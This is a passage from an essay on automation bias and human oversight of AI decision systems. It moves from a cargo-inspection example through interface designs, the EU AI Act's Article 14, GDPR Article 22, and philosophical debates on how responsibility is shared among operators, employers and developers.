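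Jovchevski and colleagues argue for the design but report no trial of it. They cite 2025 research by Wingerter and others as a sign that the design could reduce automation bias. Ghosh and colleagues tested similar questions, and their results suggest that the choice of question matters a good deal.

The question "What else do you know about the cargo?" might well prompt the inspector who has a manifest to read it. The inspector without one can only answer "Nothing", however many times the question appears. Her answers would still be useful to the port if somebody read them, because they would show which decisions its staff had no means of checking.

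### Planted errors and practice without the system

People are bad at watching for rare events, so a manager can plant errors to make them more common. Airport baggage scanners sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of an ordinary bag, then display a notice that it was a test. The port could likewise show an inspector an image of a container full of cigarettes with the recommendation "release".

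Suppose the software wrongly clears one container in 1,000 and an inspector handles 300 per shift. She would encounter a real mistake about once every three shifts and probably never find out. If the port planted three errors per shift, she would encounter about ten times as many mistakes and learn whether she had caught each planted one. The port would also learn how many mistakes she misses, provided that the planted errors resemble the software's real ones.

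However, she may start to expect errors at the planted rate and reject more correct outputs. If she rejects one more correct "release" in every 100, the crew has about three extra containers to unpack per shift, and each takes them half a day.

Planting errors in a system's recommendations can't help an inspector who sees nothing else, since a wrong recommendation to release a shipment looks the same as a correct one. If she catches none of 60 planted errors in a month, her manager might conclude that she is careless. He could find out whether she is by giving her the shipments' manifests and planting 60 more errors.

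Practising without the system addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge warned about. That loss may also explain why the clinicians mentioned earlier detected fewer tumours without AI. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people who rarely use their own judgement may lose confidence in it, and would then defer to the system more often, even when their own judgement was right.

Practising on live cases can lead to more errors. If inspectors read 50 of every 1,000 containers without the software, they would make about five errors on those 50, compared with 1.5 if they followed the software. It would be safer to practise on stored images of containers that the port has already opened, and inspectors could then learn the right answer. Practice would not help an inspector who never sees an image, but it may keep others from becoming as dependent on the software as she is.

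### Showing how sure the system is

Regulators often recommend displaying confidence scores. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, says in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that systems should provide them and hand difficult cases over to a person. A benefits system might hand over a case when an applicant's income records conflict with what she declared. The recommendation is sensible, but Sterz and colleagues report that confidence scores, like training, have inconsistent effects.

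A confidence score could help even a dependent operator if she can order a check. In a shift of 300 containers, the port's software makes about nine mistakes. If the crew checks five outputs at random, it will catch a mistake on about one shift in seven. If low scores direct the crew to refrigerated containers, where the software is wrong 41% of the time, five checks will catch about two mistakes per shift. But if the software gives those containers the same scores as the rest, the scores won't help the operator decide which outputs to check.

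Sterz and colleagues also describe conformal prediction, in which the system gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designers choose how likely the set must be to contain the right answer, say 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system goes ahead on its own. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions with the system.

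Restricting people's choices doesn't always help. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. They had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, and an AI greyed out some of the unsafe ones, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the first nine situations, the correct action was still available.

People with two options were not significantly more accurate than people with six. Accuracy rose only when the AI left a single action. Participants then had only to accept or reject it, and they rarely rejected it, so this design made the drone safer by replacing the overseer's judgement. In the last situation, where every action led to a crash, people with one option felt less responsible than the others.

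### Explanations that are cheap to check

In many experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a system's advice, whether or not it was right. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites Bansal and others (2021) for this result, and a 2025 study by Kim and others that found the same with language models. According to Steyvers and others, cited in *Who Does What?*, explanations also lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are.

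On one account, some explanations help because people compare the effort of checking the system's answer with the effort of solving the problem themselves. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone. An outline around the boxes the software took for tiles could meet this condition, because the inspector can look at one part of the image instead of all of it. A list of the numerical weights the software gave to different pixels would not meet it.

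This account also fits the results for partial explanations, which leave something out so that people have to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Leaving information out may make people think, but it also makes the suggestions harder to check.

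The content of an explanation also matters. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* reports that showing people which features influenced an AI gave them nothing to check, whereas showing them similar examples improved their decisions. People using language models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could see an inconsistency. A source can be independent information, so it could also help a dependent operator if she has time to read it.

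*Cybernetic and Epistemic* proposes that AI agents record, for every important choice, what would have made them choose differently. Suppose a coding agent chooses between two versions of a file and reports only that it kept the newer one. A reviewer has to trust that this was right. If the agent adds that the older version refers to a part of the program that no longer exists, the reviewer can check whether that part is gone. The paper illustrates the idea with projects by its author, Jérémie Lumbroso, who says they are not controlled evidence.

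### Displayed defeaters

The other design that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is Veluwenkamp and Buijsman's 2025 proposal that systems should display defeaters, or reasons to doubt an output, alongside the output. These could be undercutting, such as a warning that the input data are unreliable, but Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting ones. For instance, if a medical system diagnoses condition A from a scan, the display could show laboratory results more typical of condition B.

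Unlike a reflection machine, a display of evidence could put an operator who depends on the system in a better position to judge it. If the port's software displayed "cotton shirts" from the manifest next to its own reading of "floor tiles", an inspector on the quay without paperwork would have the same information as the inspector at her desk. The laboratory results, like the Dutch applicant's tax record, help only if the system hasn't already used them. If the designers display only evidence against the diagnosis, the doctor will also need to know how often such evidence turns up when the diagnosis is right.

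Every defeater, or reason to doubt an output, will sometimes appear next to a correct output. Suppose the software makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, and a warning appears on 60% of the mistakes and 5% of the correct outputs. About 67 outputs will carry the warning, and 18 of them, or 27%, will be wrong, so the warning is a good reason to look more closely.

Suppose the designers add four more warnings, each with its own 5% rate of false alarms, and the five together cover 90% of the mistakes. If the false alarms are independent, nearly 23% of correct outputs will carry at least one warning, and only about 11% of the outputs with warnings will be wrong. The added warnings cover more mistakes, but operators may stop reading them. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge this danger and leave it to research in each field to determine the right number of warnings. They report no trial of displayed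 defeaters either.

### When there is too much to review

Nearly all of these measures take time. An inspector who handles 300 containers in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each. If she had to spend 20 seconds answering a reflective question about each container, the questions would take 100 minutes of her shift, so she would have to inspect fewer containers or look at each for less time.

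He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied how human checking changed at a software company when the amount of work rose sharply. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

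Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

People were doing more reviewing in total, even though the percentages fell. If all these figures start from about the same date, there were 310 later pull requests for every 100 earlier ones. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, but the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many without comment as before.

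An approval without comment doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those written by AI received slightly more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to adoption. This is some evidence that reviewers weren't approving AI code without checking it.

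The company didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps many of the earlier reviews had caught little, or the automated reviewers worked well enough. But counts of reversed changes don't include unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain, and the data come from one company with an unusually large AI budget.

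He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The port could similarly ask inspectors the reflective question only about the 30 containers most likely to be misclassified. At 20 seconds each, this would take ten minutes of a shift. Inspectors would pay less attention to the other 270, so the port would need to open a few of those at random to find out what it was missing.

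## What can be required of an overseer who cannot check

The port can choose which containers its inspectors look at. A benefits office in the European Union will soon have less choice about what its staff oversee, because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide who gets benefits, and many systems for hiring, credit scoring and policing. An official who oversees one of these systems may have no more information to check it against than the inspector without a manifest.

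### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, mainly binds the provider, which is the company that develops a system. Providers have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They may build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

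- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected results
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

None of this applies yet, because the European Union postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have started to apply to many systems. The new dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and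 2 August 2028 for systems inside products already covered by EU safety law.

### Whether the overseer gets any evidence

Information about a system's limits may well help an official whose screen shows only that the system has labelled a claim as probably fraudulent. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that the documentation the Act requires includes the system's expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people. If these figures reach the official and show that the system often misjudges the self-employed, she has a reason to distrust the label on a self-employed applicant's claim. The inspector needed the same kind of figure to know that she should distrust the software on refrigerated containers.

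Tools for interpreting the output might show her which details led to the label. The power to override the label lets her change the outcome but gives her no reason to do so. A provider could therefore comply with every item on the list and still leave her without independent information about whether this applicant committed fraud.

A lawyer could look for such a guarantee elsewhere in the Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Arguably, nobody can effectively oversee a system they can't check, so "support" has to include the applicant's file. This reading is reasonable, but courts have had no occasion to rule on it. A benefits office could reply that the Act requires only proportionate measures, and that reading every file would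 defeat the purpose of the system.

### Two people and one photograph

Article 14 comes closest to requiring independent information in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. If such a system identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

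Two people who compare the same two photographs will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly matches a suspect's photograph to a number of other people. Half of them look so much like the suspect that a trained checker accepts the match 55% of the time. The rest look different enough that she accepts it only 5% of the time. On average, each checker accepts 30% of the false matches, and if their errors were independent, both would accept 9%. Instead, both will accept about 15%, because each is more likely to accept the people who closely resemble the suspect. A record showing that the matched person was at work in another city would probably be worth more than a third person looking at the photographs, but the clause doesn't require anyone to look for one.

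The clause also doesn't define "separately". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes two ways for a second person to confirm a decision. The second person can review a decision that the first has already made, or both can judge the case without knowing each other's answer. If the second checker knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match, her agreement is weaker evidence that the match is correct.

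The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers applying it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

### A duty to be aware

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have chosen to tolerate human error as long as it doesn't shift decisions to machines. But a family that loses its benefit because an official ignored a correct "genuine" label is harmed as much as if the system had made the error.

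The Act also errs in giving the duty only to the provider. Automation bias depends partly on workload, training and what an employer holds people accountable for, and the provider controls none of these. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat awareness as a matter of notification, which in practice could mean a paragraph in the manual.

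Enforcement would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind. A regulator could treat biased decisions as evidence that the provider's measures had failed, but a single decision rarely shows bias, and re-enacting an office's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who review the records, for instance by checking time stamps for signs of inattention. But the official who sees only a label may well approve it in four seconds because she has nothing else to read, so her time stamps would be misleading.

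Sometimes the parties won't even agree whether an output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the most successful group's rate. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The result is unfair by the provider's standard, but inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal, and an overseer might reasonably think the selection was fair. EU discrimination law relies less on such figures and more on context.

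*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise notes that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. Laux and Ruschemeier would like the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. The best test might be an experiment on each oversight arrangement, though they doubt legislators will want to require anything so costly. For the benefits office, a good experiment would compare officials who have the applicant's file with officials who don't.

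Article 14 may not apply to some systems, because providers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that nobody checks the provider's judgement before the system goes on sale. Officials might still rely on the system too much, whatever its designers intended.

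### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. This right doesn't depend on whether an official was aware of her biases. The law allows exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can then usually give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

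A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an employer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily enough. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as applying even if the person at the bank has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

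This seems a more honest description of what happens when an official sees only a label. It may also do more for the applicant, who has information about the case that the system lacks. His right to give his side could supply the independent information the official needs. But applicants usually give their side only after the decision, and only if they complain. A complaint also achieves little if the person who hears it has no power to look beyond the same score.

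Laux and Ruschemeier call it almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a decision, but agreement rates offer some evidence. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If two judges answer a yes-or-no question independently and are each right 95% of the time, they will agree in only 90.5% of cases. To agree in 95%, each would have to be right about 97.4% of the time. So unless the police were extremely accurate or tended to make the same mistakes as the system, its recommendations probably influenced them. Such influence isn't necessarily a fault, since an officer who knows the system is good should take its recommendations into account.

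### Oversight as an excuse for a bad system

The EDPS warns organisations against using human oversight to justify deploying defective systems. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it operated autonomously when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

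Green, whose 2022 argument about rubber stamps appears in the first section, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies also do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors avoid accountability. An agency that would struggle to defend a fraud detection system on its merits can point to the official who approves each label. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

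Zerilli and colleagues' *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019) proposes a limit on the systems themselves. It argues that, except in special circumstances, organisations shouldn't use algorithmic tools for high-stakes or safety-critical decisions unless the tools are significantly better than people in the relevant domain or subdomain. Subdomains matter at the port, where the software is better than the inspectors overall but worse on refrigerated containers. If the stakes were high enough for the proposal to apply, the port could use the software only for dry containers.

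The proposal permits the tools whose operators are least able to improve on them. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because if a system is far more accurate than anyone who could replace it, an operator who follows it blindly does less harm than one who overrules it on a hunch. The proposal would rule out a worse situation, in which an official has to follow a system that is no more accurate than she would be with the file in front of her. But someone would have to test people and the system on the same cases, and for some decisions, such as who deserves a job interview, there may be no agreed right answer.

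### Reasons to keep someone at the screen

An overseer who can't judge individual cases may still notice that the whole system has gone wrong. Suppose that on one shift in 200, a faulty scanner causes the port's software to misjudge half of the 300 containers. An inspector who notices a stripe across the images after 20 containers, and holds the rest until someone repairs the scanner, prevents about 140 mistakes without needing evidence about any particular container. Averaged over 200 shifts, this is a modest 0.7 mistakes per shift, compared with the nine that the software makes on an ordinary one.

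She can also order a check when a mistake would be very costly, as in the earlier calculations. And applicants need to be able to send their documents to someone who can change a decision. These are good reasons to employ an overseer, but they don't justify telling the public that a person has verified every decision.

Access to evidence wouldn't guarantee good oversight either. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of hiring and lending decisions by 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

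### Van den Hoven's duty to look earlier

Even if nobody can blame the inspector for believing the software when a container is in front of her, she might have been able to do something before her shift began. Van den Hoven argued that "enslaved" operators aren't morally responsible for the disasters they cause, but he uses this possibility of acting earlier to give them back some of the responsibility.

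Rooksby explains that van den Hoven starts from Robert Goodin's account of tasks, in which someone who takes on a task must ensure that it gets done and that nobody comes to harm in the process. Van den Hoven adds a meta-task responsibility, a duty to ensure that conditions make both possible. The inspector might therefore have to ask which containers the port tested the software on, and whether she can see the manifests. If she never asked, her dependence on the software is only a partial excuse.

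The idea is attractive because the operator can't investigate the system in the few seconds before a decision, but she might be able to on a quiet afternoon. It also makes sense of the common feeling that "the computer told me to" is a poor defence, even when the speaker couldn't have known that the computer was wrong.

### The French police officers

Rooksby thinks that van den Hoven excuses operators too readily. She discusses French police officers who shot and killed a driver after their computer wrongly reported that the car was stolen. The computer had not recommended any course of action, and Rooksby assumes that the officers had less deadly options. So even if they couldn't have known that the car wasn't stolen, they could have avoided killing the driver.

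Rooksby relies on the philosopher Ronald Milo's account, in which ignorance excuses an act only if the person couldn't have avoided the act, given their ignorance, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to avoid the ignorance. On Rooksby's assumptions, the officers may meet the condition about ignorance but not the one about the act. We can hold them responsible for what they did with the information without holding them responsible for believing it.

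This is convincing, but the case is easy. Shooting the driver would probably have been wrong even if the car had been stolen, so the computer's mistake doesn't explain what was wrong with the act. The inspector's case is different, because releasing a container of floor tiles is what she should do. When an act would have been right had the output been true, an operator with discretion is at fault only if she took too great a risk that the output was false. How much she is to blame depends on the stakes and her alternatives. As Rooksby accepts, an operator may have no real choice if her system gives orders and she has no reasonable alternative to following them.

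### What one employee can guarantee

Rooksby's other objection is that meta-task responsibility asks too much of individual employees. She begins with a man who acts on his own and has to feed his dog. If he buys its meat on Saturdays, he must keep Saturdays free and know which bus goes to the butcher. He may also have to make sure the shop will have meat. She thinks that even his duty should extend only to reasonable steps.

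To guarantee that he can do his job without harm, an inspector who works in an organisation would have to make sure that the equipment works and that every colleague he relies on does their job properly. Rooksby argues that these duties belong first to the group, which can give them to a manager, a monitor or an outside assessor. If the port has commissioned a proper test of its software, there seems little point in each inspector commissioning another.

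Most inspectors couldn't carry out such a test. An inspector might notice that the software has no category for refrigerated cargo, but she has almost no chance of finding a programming bug or an unexpected interaction between two systems. If she hired an expert, she couldn't judge the expert's report, so she would depend on the expert instead. Information systems also contain data that people have entered, and a junior employee with a duty to guarantee the accuracy of that data might have to find out whether her own superiors had falsified it.

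Rooksby concedes that if the duty belongs to the group, it may be unclear who should answer for a disaster. Her account works best for equals who plan a task together, which doesn't describe most workplaces. At the port, a few managers chose the software and decided which documents each quay receives. It seems fair for the duty to fall mainly on them, since the inspectors had no say.

Inspectors would keep some smaller duties. Rooksby points out that hardly anyone works under time pressure all day, so employees can use the rest of their time to think about their working conditions, notice oddities in the system and report them. She says employers should support this with extra time and training, and should explore channels such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office. A complaint also has to reach someone who will investigate it, which did not happen when Horizon's users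 called the helpline.

### Handing over authority

Kuflik reached a similar conclusion in *Computers in Control* (1999), which asks how far people may transfer authority to machines. He thinks autonomous people can reasonably defer to greater expertise, including a computer's, but can't reasonably give up what he calls background oversight. They must be ready to review from time to time whether the computer is doing what they authorised it to do, and to withdraw its authority if it isn't. Unlike Van den Hoven's duty, which concerns the conditions in which someone works, Kuflik's requires people to keep reconsidering their decision to trust. The inspector can't fulfil most of this duty, because only the port, which authorised the software, can withdraw that authority, and only the port has the resources to open enough containers to find out whether it should.

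Cummings, an engineer who has studied weapon control interfaces, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006) that automation can act as a "moral buffer". Users may come to see the computer as a legitimate authority and feel less accountable for what happens. The drone experiment described earlier found something similar when participants had only one option left. But people can feel less responsible without being less responsible, and the inspector with the manifest on her desk is just as much at fault if the screen makes her feel innocent. An operator who really has no choice may in fact be less responsible.

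Some people seem to use the buffer deliberately. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers didn't consider risk assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. They also cite a 2023 paper by Pozzi on NarxCare, a system that American doctors consult before prescribing opioids. Doctors who prescribe against its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", and in the worst case could lose their licence. These professionals defer to the system without trusting it, so training them to trust it less would not solve the problem.

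Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) argue that clinicians must comply with outputs they can't assess on the spot, which leaves them less discretion than Rooksby leaves the police. If they are right, it would be unfair to blame a clinician when such an output turns out to be wrong, and the people who could have prevented her dependence bear more responsibility. But whether she is obliged to comply depends on what else she can do. The night doctor in the earlier example could safely keep a patient in for observation because the hospital had a bed. A hospital that pays for spare beds, second tests and a colleague on call gives its doctors more freedom to doubt a system, even if they understand it no better.

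### Whether deferring is wrong in itself

Deferring to the system might be objectionable even when it causes no accident. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias, in which an operator follows the system despite seeing contrary evidence, interferes with her autonomy and with a duty to use her own judgement when the stakes are high.

Their clearest example is a radiologist whose system classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, and he is confident that both are warning signs. If he discharges the patient without follow-up, he acts against his own belief. Many philosophers hold that people act autonomously only if they aren't acting on beliefs they could easily see are inconsistent. By that standard, the radiologist's action isn't autonomous.

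Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the system more than himself. In his case, they appeal to the ability to revise one's beliefs, which autonomy also requires. He needn't lose faith in the system after one mistake. But if he repeatedly gives up correct judgements for wrong outputs and still trusts the system as much as before, there is reason to question whether he is using that ability.

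They also argue that an institution's practices may eventually lead a doctor to stop regarding herself as entitled to decide. A hospital may require a long justification whenever she departs from the system's advice and none when she follows it. Her skills may fade, and she may see the system succeed repeatedly on routine cases. Some philosophers think that a person must regard herself as entitled to decide in order to act autonomously.

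The argument from duty draws on the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people think a human should always make the decision to kill, because a machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life. Jovchevski and colleagues extend this argument to other high-stakes decisions. The person who decides owes those affected a justification based on reasons about their case. If she says only that there was evidence against the output but the system is usually right, she has given a reason about the system instead. Jovchevski and colleagues consider an error made this way more troubling than the same error by a machine to which somebody had openly delegated the decision.

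Reliability is not obviously the wrong sort of reason to follow a system. A patient wants the right diagnosis, and if the system is right about 95% of nodules like his and the radiologist is right about 80%, following the system may be the best way to show concern for him. Jovchevski and colleagues can accept some of this. They allow a doctor to follow the output after thinking critically about it, and they say deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify. They object to someone who had contrary evidence and answered it only by citing the system's record.

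Most of these objections don't apply to an operator who has no contrary evidence. She holds no belief that conflicts with the output, and she hasn't ignored a series of mistakes, because nobody told her of any. The argument about institutions may apply to her even more than to the radiologist, since she can hardly regard herself as an authority on a file she isn't allowed to see, but her employer is at fault for withholding it.

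The argument from duty puts the benefits official in a more awkward position. Suppose she stops a family's payments because of a fraud label. She can't give them a reason specific to their case, which is what human judgement was supposed to provide. That doesn't mean she wronged them by deferring, since she would have had no such reason for overruling the label either. But she would wrong them if she claimed to have judged their case, for instance by signing a letter that said so.

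### How the duties divide

The table shows what each view asks of the three parties, with "employer" standing for any organisation that uses a system.

| View | Operator | Employer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No direct duty under Article 14 | Choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
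| Green | Not the main safeguard | Justify the system and show that people can oversee it | Answer for faults instead of leaving them to the overseer |
| Van den Hoven | See to it that she can do her task without harm | The same, for each manager's own task | The same, for each developer's own task |
| Rooksby | Use her discretion well and report oddities | Arrange checks, and give staff time, training and a way to complain | Depends on the case |
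| Kuflik | May defer to greater expertise | Review the system and withdraw its authority if it fails | – |
| Jovchevski and colleagues | Use her own judgement when evidence contradicts the system | Avoid penalising disagreement | Build in questions or reasons for doubt |

Kuflik writes about whoever hands over authority, in most workplaces the employer. Van den Hoven's row is the only one in which the operator is responsible for her own working conditions. If that responsibility is limited to Rooksby's "reasonable steps", the position is close to Rooksby's own. An inspector who has asked for the manifests and received no answer has probably done enough.

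The port has to send the inspector the manifests, because the developer doesn't hold them and she can't collect them from across town while the lorry waits. The developer can tell the port how accurate the software is on each type of container, which neither the port nor the inspector could easily find out alone. If the port decides that sending every manifest would cost too much, it could at least add a button to her screen for "accepted, no means of checking". Pressing it would take her no longer than pressing "release", and nobody could later count her acceptance as evidence that the software was right.
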